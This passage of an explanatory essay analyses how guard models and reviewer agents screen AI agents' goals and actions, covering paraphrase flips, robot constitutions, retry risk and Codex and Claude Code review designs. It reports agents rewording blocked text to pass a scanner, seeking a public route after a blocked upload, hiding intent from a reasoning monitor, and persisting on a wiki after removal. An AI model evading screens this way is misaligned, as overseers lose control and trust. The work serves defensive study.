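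Poor paraphrases can't explain all of the differences in scores. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked two sets of sentences by hand, one of polite refusals and one of expressions of agreement. The larger Llama Guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, but in reply to at least one prompt, it scored that sentence 0.96 lower than a standard refusal. The two refusals mean the same thing, and neither is harmful.

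### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then tried to repair the guard models without any new human labels. Their training works in four steps.

1. Collect an original text and its paraphrases, score them all with the guard model, and use the spread of scores to choose sets for training.
2. Convert each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and measure whether the set is skewed, with most scores bunched together and a few trailing off to one side.
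3. Choose one target score for the whole set. If a few wordings look much safer than the rest, the target is low, for instance the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is high, such as the 75th percentile. If there is no clear skew, it lies slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile.
4. Adjust a small number of added weights in the model so that every wording's score moves towards the target.

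Suppose five wordings score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the model to call all five safe because of two outliers. The skew-aware rule chooses 0.25 instead, which would teach the model to call all five unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos also tested the mean. It often gave the lowest flip rates, but largely by raising scores in general, since a model that calls everything safe never flips. No text was left in the confidently unsafe band, and accuracy on a separate test fell by about 1%.

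The skew-aware rule has its own weakness, because it follows the majority of wordings even when the majority is wrong. If the five scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target is 0.75. These could be the scores for five wordings of G0, of which only the two that contain "delete" scored low. Training would then teach the model to accept the deletion however the agent words it, and the flip rate would still improve.

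The average flip rate for confidently unsafe texts across the six models fell from 52% to 8%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human labels, rose by one to three percentage points for five models and fell very slightly for the sixth. The ShieldGemma models' accuracy stayed below 50%, which is no better than chance.

The gain is smaller for a screen that only accepts or rejects. Pinneri and Louizos also report flips for all texts on each side of the 0.5 threshold, without a separate middle band. For texts that first scored as unsafe, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45% after training. For texts that first scored as safe, it rose in five of the six models, in the worst case from 0.8% to 3.6%. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that training moved texts between bands, so the confidently unsafe band then held a different selection of texts.

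Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that divides every log-odds value by the same number T, shows how large this effect can be. With T = 5, which the ShieldGemma models needed, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39. Scores stay on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, so no verdict changes. Yet the flip rate of the larger ShieldGemma, averaged over the three bands, dropped from 30% to 1%. Comparing guard models by flip rate therefore requires the rates on each side of the threshold that the screen will use.

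Temperature scaling is also useful for making scores match actual probabilities. The rule for choosing a threshold by how bad each kind of mistake is assumes that a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance, but most of these models were badly overconfident. The consistency training reduced this calibration error by about a third for Llama Guard but increased it for both versions of Granite Guardian, which had started out much better calibrated.

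Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training generalized by rewriting answers in Shakespearean, overly dramatic, legal and pirate styles, none of which appeared in the training. The label-flip rates before and after training were as follows.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58% → 37% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 85% → 27% | 13% → 17% |
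| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20% → 17% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27% → 17% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% → 18% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% → 25% | 12% → 10% |

After the training, confidently unsafe texts flipped less often for every model, but confidently safe texts flipped more often for three of the six. Even before the training, between 6% and 49% of confidently safe texts flipped when reworded in an unfamiliar style, so the figure of under 1% holds only for ordinary paraphrases. Few agents will write in a pirate style, but one that works on contracts might well propose to "effect the disposal of superseded project records".

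### Harmless text in alarming words

Guard models also reject harmless requests, and how often depends heavily on the model. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, examined five classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and a later Llama Guard. The test used paraphrases of 150 harmless requests from two collections designed to look harmful, like asking how to kill a computer process. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. In the earlier mix of 20 bad goals among 1,000, those rates would mean between 49 and about 900 false alarms. An agent's harmless goals are not all worded this misleadingly, so the real number would probably be lower.

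Punjabi proposes setting the threshold by a permutation test. The test assumes that a harmless request is interchangeable with its paraphrases, so the original should be equally likely to take any place when all of them are ranked by score. With 19 paraphrases, the original would rank as the most suspicious one time in 20, so a screen that rejects a text only when it ranks first would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever classifier produced the scores. However, the originals' ranks were clearly uneven for all five classifiers, so the particular wording did affect the scores.

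Recalibrating the five classifiers along these lines lowered their false alarm rates to between 11% and 23%, but it also lowered the share of harmful requests they caught from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%. The other four caught only 10% to 14%, roughly the rate at which they rejected harmless text, so their rejections were almost no evidence that a request was harmful. Much of the classifiers' success at the default setting evidently came from rejecting anything that sounded dangerous.

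Evaluations of defenses tend to miss this kind of instability. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) notes that they report how many attacks a defense stops and how much it reduces usefulness, but not whether it makes verdicts on harmless paraphrases more erratic. To measure that, the paper introduces 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters with the same intent but different wording. A similar test for goals would group G5, the honest revision that compresses the files, with other wordings of the same proposal and check whether the screen accepts them all.

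One way to address over-rejection is to treat the guard model's output as advice instead of a decision. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues have the guard model produce a risk label and a short explanation. The system puts these before the original request, and the main model answers again. This would be a weak safeguard for self-proposed goals because it returns the decision to the model that wrote the goal. The explanation could still help that model revise a rejected goal.

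### AutoRT, where a judge screened robots' own tasks

The closest thing to a direct test of a judge on self-proposed goals is almost three years old. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months to collect training data. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, and one person typically supervised three to five robots at a time.

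A robot drove up to a group of objects, and a vision-language model described the scene. A language model then proposed tasks for the robot. Its prompt contained a "robot constitution", a list of rules. The foundational rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human. Safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Other rules described the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm.

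The proposer didn't always follow the rules, so a second prompt screened its output. For each task, a language model either chose how the robot should attempt it (under a person's remote control, by a fixed routine or with a learned controller) or gave a reason for rejecting it. The system then picked at random from the accepted tasks. Ahn and colleagues describe this screen as the model criticizing its own output, which suggests that the proposer and the screen could miss the same problems.

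To measure how well the screen works in ordinary use, the researchers labeled all 259 tasks that the system generated in 64 scenes. They judged 31 unsuitable, meaning unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The screen rejected 17 of those (55%). It let 214 tasks through in total, so it must also have rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable ones.

| | Screen rejects | Screen accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 unsuitable tasks | 17 | 14 (misses) |
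| 228 acceptable tasks | 28 (false alarms) | 200 |

Recall was therefore 0.55 and precision 0.38. The false alarms did little harm because the robots had plenty of other tasks, and Ahn and colleagues say they prefer rejecting too many tasks to rejecting too few. All 14 misses occurred when the system was planning tasks for a person to carry out by remote control. The prompt for those tasks encouraged the proposer to vary its suggestions, which Ahn and colleagues blame for the mistakes. The human operators refused the missed tasks, providing a final check that most software agents lack.

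A second experiment tested how much the written rules contributed. The researchers set up five scenes with things a robot should leave alone, including knives, lifelike toy animals and people. They gave the proposer one of three prompts, which asked for unsafe tasks, contained no rules, or contained the constitution. They then screened the tasks with either a minimal prompt or one that included the constitution. The last two columns here show the numbers of acceptable tasks rejected, calculated by subtraction from the researchers' figures.

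| Proposer's prompt | Unsuitable tasks rejected, minimal screen | Unsuitable tasks rejected, screen with rules | Acceptable tasks rejected, minimal screen | Acceptable tasks rejected, screen with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 4 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| No rules | 12 of 41 | 35 of 41 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Constitution | 2 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 35 | 10 of 35 |

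For the constitution prompt and the screen with rules, the paper prints 26 of 39 as the share of unsuitable tasks rejected, but the correct figure is 10 of 15. This proposer wrote only 15 unsuitable tasks. Of the 30 tasks that passed the screen, 25 were acceptable, so the screen missed five unsuitable tasks and rejected the other ten. The error is probably a copying mistake, because both fractions come to 67% and 26/39 appears correctly elsewhere in the same table.

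Adding the rules to the screen raised its catch from 4 to 34 of the 36 unsuitable tasks (94%) from the proposer that had been asked for unsafe ones. The rules helped less as the proposals became less blatant. With them, the screen caught 85% of the unsuitable tasks from the proposer without rules, 67% from the one given the constitution and 55% in ordinary use. The groups are small, especially the one with 15 tasks, and the scenes differ between the two experiments. But the pattern makes sense, because a proposer given the rules will leave out the obvious violations, which are easy for a judge to catch. Testing a screen only on blatantly bad goals will therefore overstate how well it works.

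AutoRT did not test whether rewording a task would change the judge's decision. The judge received each task only in the proposer's wording, so the results don't show whether it would have rejected "hand the scissors to the visitor" but accepted "pass the cutting tool to the person at the table".

### Better rules for the judge

Google DeepMind's later work on robots focused on the rules a judge applies. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test built from pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and science fiction. Each item gives a situation and an instruction, and people labeled whether the instruction was undesirable. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read a constitution, or written set of rules, and answered whether the instruction violated it.

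Whether a goal is acceptable often depends on the situation. Using a chainsaw on a table leg is a reasonable task for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Likewise, a judge assessing G1 needs information about what the archive contains.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions. People wrote some, and a language model generated others by describing how everyday scenes could go wrong and writing rules to prevent it. The model also improved its rules automatically by repeatedly finding a case in which a rule would give the wrong result and writing an amendment to cover it. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring a human would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amendment refers to minimizing harm. In the archive, "Never delete project files" would wrongly block the removal of a duplicate, and an amendment might add "unless a verified copy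 exists elsewhere".

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| "No Rules" | 30 | 64.8% |
| "You Decide" | 63 | 76.1% |
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |

The gains over no constitution are modest, at most about five points here. They may be partly due to a difference in the question, since the judge without a constitution assessed whether the instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule. Amending Asimov's laws ten times made them worse. The best short constitution beat one that was 300 times as long.

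Long constitutions did much better than short ones when the researchers deliberately made the judge unreliable by telling it that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it still had to obey the constitution. Agreement fell to 61.3% with the short "Good Person" rules and to 80.9% with the 128 long ones. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of this 80.9% and the normal 87.7%. A general rule relies mostly on the model's own judgment, while a specific one such as "do not exit the fenced area" requires hardly any. This is an argument for screening with rules about checkable outcomes, such as whether a readable copy of each file will remain, over rules that ask the agent to be careful with data.

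Specific rules can also lead to overly literal mistakes. In a live video demonstration, the judge correctly allowed a person to cut a banana with a knife, with a violation score of 0%, and objected to cutting a hand, with a score of 92%. On another occasion it rejected cutting the banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues consider that a moral question on which people differ. A judge that applied "Do not delete project files" this literally would reject G5, because a compression program may remove each original file after packing it.

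The design suits self-proposed goals particularly well in one respect, because the judge returns a reason, the relevant rule and a suggested fix along with its verdict. When the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, it suggested turning the stove off first. An agent can use such a fix directly to revise a rejected goal honestly.

### Naming a danger and judging an action

An instruction's effects are harder to judge than the dangers in a scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests these two abilities separately in a successor test, ASIMOV-2.0. Its 319 written scenarios come from real injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. A model first picks the most likely injury from four options. It then judges whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once,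 would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury 92% of the time on average. The top models scored 74% on the effect of the action and 66% on how severe any injury would be after it. These were the leading models of September 2025, and later ones have probably improved. The gap still matters because a screen has to judge proposed actions. A judge that can explain why losing files is dangerous may be less good at working out that a particular cleanup will lose them. Smaller models were generally weaker, and an operator who checks every goal an agent writes will be tempted to use a small one.

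Developers can also train a model on written rules beforehand instead of putting them in a prompt. Jindal and colleagues did this for physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". In the original test, a model saw a picture and had to point to the objects that a robot with the stated limits could handle. The best existing model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%. The researchers then trained models on examples that reasoned through the limits before answering, and these models beat all the leading ones on this kind of task. The score counts only the forbidden objects that a model points to, so a model that pointed to nothing would score perfectly. The result therefore gives little evidence about false alarms.

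### Judges and the style of a text

Like the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested, language-model judges are sensitive to wording. In the misinformation study by Fillies and colleagues, general language models missed more false statements the further the wording moved from the original. Pinneri and Louizos also cite earlier work showing that reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers during its training, respond to superficial features such as length and style. A judge that responded to the same features would be more likely to approve a goal that comes with two paragraphs of careful justification than the same goal stated in six words. This matters for agents because a language model can easily produce such a justification for any goal.

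The size of the problem depends heavily on the judge and the question it is asked. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, Qwen 1.5 4B failed to recognize 43% of the closely similar pairs in its validation test. The pairwise judge of Yang and colleagues, a much stronger model, did far better on rephrased exam questions, but the two tests differ in difficulty, so not all of that gap comes from the models. An operator can also reduce the influence of style by having the program pass the judge only the goal and the facts about the workspace, without the proposer's arguments for the goal.

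### Current systems

By 2026, the robot tests had moved from judging written instructions to stopping actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. This benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help suits a vague goal like G2, "Halve the size of the archive". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), reports significant gains in following safety instructions but still tells users not to rely on the models for safety-critical work.

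Current models often refuse plainly harmful tasks without a separate screen. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six models controlling a two-armed robot. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These refusals are a useful last line of defense, but when an agent sets its own goal, refusal depends on the same model that proposed the goal.

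*LEASH* (2026) puts a separate reviewer model between a robot's planner and its body. False alarms were rare, but the number of misses depended on the planner. The reviewer missed between 25 and 33 unsafe actions when the planner was GPT-6 Luna, compared with 13 when it was Gemini 4 Argon, which was good at spatial reasoning but sometimes didn't follow the written policy. AutoRT's catch rate also changed with the prompt given to the model that proposed goals, so an operator who replaces that model should measure the filter's error rates again, even if the filter is unchanged.

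## Rewording after a rejection

Researchers usually measure a screen's miss rate by testing it on each bad goal once. But an agent can often reword a rejected goal and try again, so the operator needs to know how likely the screen is to accept at least one of several wordings. That chance can be far higher than the miss rate for a single try.

### Several tries at the same goal

Suppose a screen misses any one wording of a bad goal with probability p. If its verdicts are independent, it catches all of n wordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss follows the same formula as the label flips in guard models:

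1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 5%, this comes to 40% after 10 tries and 64% after 20.

However, the verdicts on different wordings of a goal may not be independent. For example, the screen might miss 5% of bad goals because its rules leave out one kind of harm. It would then pass every wording of those goals and reject every wording of the others, so rewording would not raise the chance of a miss above 5%. A test that uses one wording per goal would give 5% whether or not the verdicts are independent.

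What separates the two cases is the correlation between verdicts. If q is the chance that two wordings of the same bad goal both pass, the correlation is

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 when the verdicts are independent and 1 when all wordings of a goal get the same verdict. The two middle rows of this table are invented cases with values between 0 and 1.

| Which bad goals pass | Correlation | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 20 tries |
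|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any goal, 5% of the time | 0 | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| Half the goals, 10% of the time | 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 44% |
| A tenth of the goals, 50% of the time | 0.47 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of the goals, every time | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of just 0.05 lowers the risk after 20 tries from 64% to 44%. Real screens fall between the top and bottom rows. Pinneri and Louizos found label flips that rule out the bottom row for guard models, but their published rates don't give the correlation.

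A tester can easily measure how often rewording gets a bad goal past a filter by writing, say, 20 wordings of each goal, recording every verdict, and reporting the share of goals missed at least once after each number of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores one of its robustness tests this way, counting the model as successful only if it responds safely to all n attempts. The score doesn't assume that tries are independent, because repeated failures on the same item count only once.

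### Where rewordings come from

An agent may reword a rejected goal because it is deliberately persisting. It may also do so without intent, either by chance or because training has rewarded it for getting goals accepted.

A rejected goal can come back reworded by chance, because a language model picks each word at random from the likely ones. In the same surroundings, the same model can write "Delete the old project files" in one run and "Remove outdated files from the archive" in the next. How much this raises the risk depends on what else the proposer might write. The screen from the first worked example misses 20% of bad goals and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones. Suppose a system with this screen requests a new goal until one passes, much as Habitats requests replacements when a program fails to run.

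If one proposal in five is bad, the first try ends with an accepted bad goal 4% of the time and an accepted good goal 72% of the time. With unlimited retries, the chance of ending with a bad goal rises only to 4/(4 + 72), or 5.3%. But if the disk is nearly full and four proposals in five are ways of deleting the archive, the first try ends with an accepted bad goal 16% of the time, and unlimited retries raise this to 16/(16 + 18), or 47%. The screen's error rates are the same in both cases. Retries add more risk in the second because the nearly full disk keeps leading the agent to propose deleting the archive.

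If an agent is trained by reinforcement learning and part of its reward depends on the filter accepting its goals, training can make the wordings that pass even more common, regardless of what the agent would do to pursue those goals.

A formula that Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, apply to self-generated tasks shows what such training would ideally produce. If π₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and r(x) is the reward, the best trained model writes x with probability

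q(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, the proposer writes G0 with probability 0.6, the rewording G1 with 0.3 and the honest revision G5 with 0.1, and the keyword list rejects only G0. Accepted goals now earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, each accepted goal's weight is multiplied by e², about 7.4. After division by Z, the probability of G0 falls to 0.17, while G1 rises to 0.62 and G5 to 0.21.

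G1 was three times as likely as G5 before training and still is afterwards, because both goals pass the filter and a reward for acceptance does not favor the honest revision. In practice, training preserves this ratio only approximately, and the model may settle on whichever accepted wording it produces first.

Selection can have the same effect even if nobody trains the proposer. In Deng and colleagues' system, the model that writes tasks never changes. It suggests a revision of each task, and a program is more likely to keep the revision if it scores well. An agent framework that kept accepted goals as examples for the next round would favor wordings that pass the filter.

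The same pressure affects monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained against such a monitor learned to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

In deliberate persistence, the model responds to a rejection by choosing new wording to get past it. Chance or training might have produced the same sentence, so a screen that reads only the goal can't identify which cause was responsible. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the cause, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, even though it violated safety restrictions less often overall.

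### Less word overlap, more repetition

The clearest measured case of training that rewards new wording without new content is a harmless one involving math problems. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined R-Zero, a self-play system in which one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. No person supplies the questions or the answers.

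R-Zero rewards the Challenger for questions of middling difficulty. The Solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − λP.

The first term is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers agree. If nine out of ten agree, the question is probably too easy and scores only 0.1. P is a penalty for repetition, and λ is its weight. To calculate P, the program groups similar questions in the current batch using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. If 10 questions in a batch of 100 are grouped together, each has a penalty of 0.10.

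Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it called duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, even though the penalty fell steadily, which would normally suggest that the questions were becoming more varied. The Solver's average math score also fell, from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's score.

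The 84% includes many pairs that would not count as rewordings of a goal, because the judge was told to call two problems duplicates if they required the same core technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The number of earlier questions also grows with every round, so a close match becomes easier to find even if the Challenger keeps writing questions in the same way. But that should affect any system tested this way, and the duplicate rate of the repaired version, R-Diverse, went down.

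One of the two reasons the penalty failed was that it compared each question only with others in the current batch. The Challenger could therefore return, without penalty, to a type of question that had earned a high reward two rounds earlier. A screen that keeps no record of its rejections has the same flaw, which even a perfect measure of meaning would not fix.

The penalty also measured only the wording. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the number of rabbits on a farm where chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. Finding the number of cars in a parking lot where motorcycles and cars make up 35 vehicles with 94 wheels is the same problem in other words. BLEU would find little overlap between the two, so the Challenger could put both in one batch with almost no penalty. Remembering every past question would not help much, because the program would still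 compare the questions word by word.

The reward was higher for questions that were moderately hard for the Solver and shared few words with the rest of the batch. Retelling a familiar problem is an easy way to meet both conditions, and nothing suggests that the Challenger intended any of this.

### A memory and a translation into code

R-Diverse deals with the missing memory by storing an embedding of every usable question from earlier rounds. For each new question, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any stored question, s_max, and the average similarity to all of them, s_mean. It then subtracts from the reward

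½ max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ max(0, s_mean − 0.25).

The highest similarity catches a copy of a stored question, while the average catches a question that copies none of them but falls in an area the Challenger has already covered heavily. If the closest stored question has a similarity of 0.90 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A question can earn at most 0.5 for its difficulty, so this penalty removes at least half of that reward. The system also mixes stored questions into the Solver's training so that the Solver doesn't forget what it has learned.

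To look past the wording, R-Diverse translates each question into a program before comparing it with others. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python function that would solve the problem. Its instructions forbid comments and descriptive names, so chickens and rabbits become x and y, and they move the numbers out of the main part of the function. For the farm, the program solves

x + y = n₁ and 2x + 4y = n₂.

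The parking lot gives the same two equations. An embedding model for code then turns each program into a vector, and small differences in how the coding model wrote the program have little effect on that vector. R-Diverse uses these vectors for both the comparison within a batch and the memory.

With both changes, the share of questions that GPT-4o labeled duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over the run. The Solver's score rose in all five rounds, reaching 52.6. The added steps did not slow training. With some other savings, a round took about six hours instead of seven and a half.

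These results support the diagnosis, but over half the questions still counted as duplicates, and the improvement may be overstated. The judge saw only the three stored questions closest by cosine similarity, and the Challenger's training had penalized that kind of similarity. A duplicate whose program looked unusual could have escaped both the penalty and the judge. The Challenger may have partly learned to vary the programs, as R-Zero's Challenger had learned to vary the words.

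Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and recorded the Solver's average score on seven math tests.

| Version of R-Diverse | Average math score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.59 |
| Without the memory penalty and the stored questions in training | 49.62 |
| Without the memory penalty only | 49.88 |
| Without the stored questions in training only | 51.18 |
| Without the translation and the code embedding | 50.50 |
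| Without the translation only | 50.79 |
| Without the code embedding only | 51.05 |

Every part seems to help, and the memory penalty helps most. But the table measures how well the Solver does math, not how often the Challenger repeats itself, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from the missing memory and how much from BLEU. The differences are also small and come from a single four-billion-parameter model. Between two successive rounds of the full system, the score on one of the seven tests, AIME 2025, dropped from 11.7 to 2.2, enough to move the average by more than a point.

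The repair would be harder to apply to an agent's goals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation into code may not work in fields that are difficult to formalize. A math problem includes all the information needed to write its program, but a program for "Clear out stale archive material" has to specify which files are stale and what clearing them out involves.

Not all systems after R-Diverse have adopted the repair. Deng and colleagues still use a BLEU penalty within each batch. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps R-Zero's reward, including its repetition penalty, but adds a memory that depends less on wording. The memory stores the causes of the Solver's mistakes, retrieves similar causes by embedding, and uses a language model to confirm matches even when the descriptions differ. An agent's screen could store its reasons for rejecting goals in the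 same way. The reason "Would destroy the only copy" applies to many more future goals than the text of the rejected goal, "Delete the old project files to free disk space".

### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose proposal is refused can drop the aim, ask a person, revise the proposal honestly or keep pursuing the aim anyway. Developers of coding agents have begun to publish evidence on what agents do after a refusal. Their screens mostly check actions, such as running a command or sending data, and the agents are usually working on tasks that people gave them. The evidence is therefore more about how agents react to refusals than about how well the screens assess goals.

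OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval for any action that reaches outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a second agent that approves or refuses these actions in place of a person. They note that training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a refusal as another obstacle, so they keep the two roles separate.

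In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

That figure is encouraging, but Trębacz and colleagues don't explain who judged the solutions acceptable. If it was the same reviewer, a rewording that the reviewer missed would count as a success along with the honest revisions. They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but don't report how often they found any. To tell rewordings from honest revisions, someone would have to compare each refused action with its replacement and check whether the reason for the refusal still applied.

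Anthropic gives less precise figures for its own coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after a block the agent "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user directly. One of the three internal incidents it describes began when an upload to an internal drive failed. The agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The screen blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. The agent had kept its aim of sharing the report and switched to a method with a worse result, so dropping a failed approach is not a sign of an honest revision.

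Persistence seems to depend on the model, especially on how long it can work alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer model, built to work for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case it rewrote a text that a scanner had blocked, and stated both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. This is among the clearest published examples of deliberate rewording, although the text was not a goal.

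An agent that returns to a rejected goal may sometimes have forgotten the rejection. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. An agent could forget a refusal from early in a long run in the same way, and the agent that Nachkov and colleagues built would forget it between runs.

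OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added safeguards, and reported no serious circumvention in several weeks after restoring access. In tests of browsing and office work, its later GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. So a model's capability alone doesn't determine how it responds to a refusal.

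The public record is incomplete, however. OpenAI agents kept posting on a German programming wiki in 2026 after its administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Developers' own accounts are the best available evidence on refusals, but they probably include too few of the bad cases.

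An agent that sets its own goals might behave better or worse than these coding agents. No user is waiting for the result, so dropping a goal does little harm. But the agent may have nobody to ask, and it will keep having the same idea while the disk stays full.

### Giving reasons and limiting attempts

Three published designs handle refusals in similar ways. OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the design for Codex, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one for Claude Code. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for a browser agent.

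| System | What the agent receives | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The reason, and an instruction to find a materially safer way or ask the user | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent's current turn ends with a warning |
| Claude Code | The reason, and an instruction to find a safer path without going around the block | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in total | A person takes over; if nobody is there, the run ends |
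| Chrome | Feedback for making a new plan | Repeated failures, with no published number | The agent can return control to the user |

Giving the agent a reason for a block allows an honest revision and also makes false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic reports that its screen blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents. If each of these blocks ended the session, long tasks would often fail. When the agent knows the reason, it usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

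The same reason could help an agent looking for wording that will pass. Both companies therefore tell the agent not to seek the blocked result by another route. Anthropic also keeps the agent's own messages away from the screen, which reads only what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, so an agent can't win approval on its second try by arguing better. When Anthropic tested a version that included the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, the screen did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

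The limits on attempts don't require the screen to recognize a rewording, because Codex and Claude Code count every refusal, whatever it was for. A rule such as "three tries per goal" would have to determine whether two goals were the same, which keyword lists and embeddings do badly. But counting every refusal also includes unrelated false alarms. An agent whose ordinary work looks alarming, such as one that cleans up temporary files all day, could reach the limit without ever proposing anything harmful.

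Codex and Claude Code need their second limits because the first counts only consecutive refusals. OpenAI notes that any result other than a refusal resets the count to zero. An agent that also makes many routine requests that are approved could therefore be refused any number of times without reaching three in a row.

Anthropic's screen missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its authority. If the verdicts on repeated tries were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 43% after three tries (1 − 0.83³) and 98% after 20. With only 52 cases, the miss rate for a single try could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

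The risk from repetition is probably lower than the formula gives. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. This error depends more on the conversation than on the command's wording, so a reworded command would often get the same verdict. Nobody has published the verdicts on repeated attempts that would settle the question.

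A count of refusals is also weak evidence of whether an agent is spreading a harmful plan over several acceptable steps. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run, assesses what the sequence is leading to, and can pause the session and alert the user. The company then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

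Handing the decision to a person works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among the routine requests in a coding session. 13.6% refused it, while the automated screen blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the automated screen. The testers were also not working on their own files, and people with something to lose might do better. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for a person's decision only rarely.

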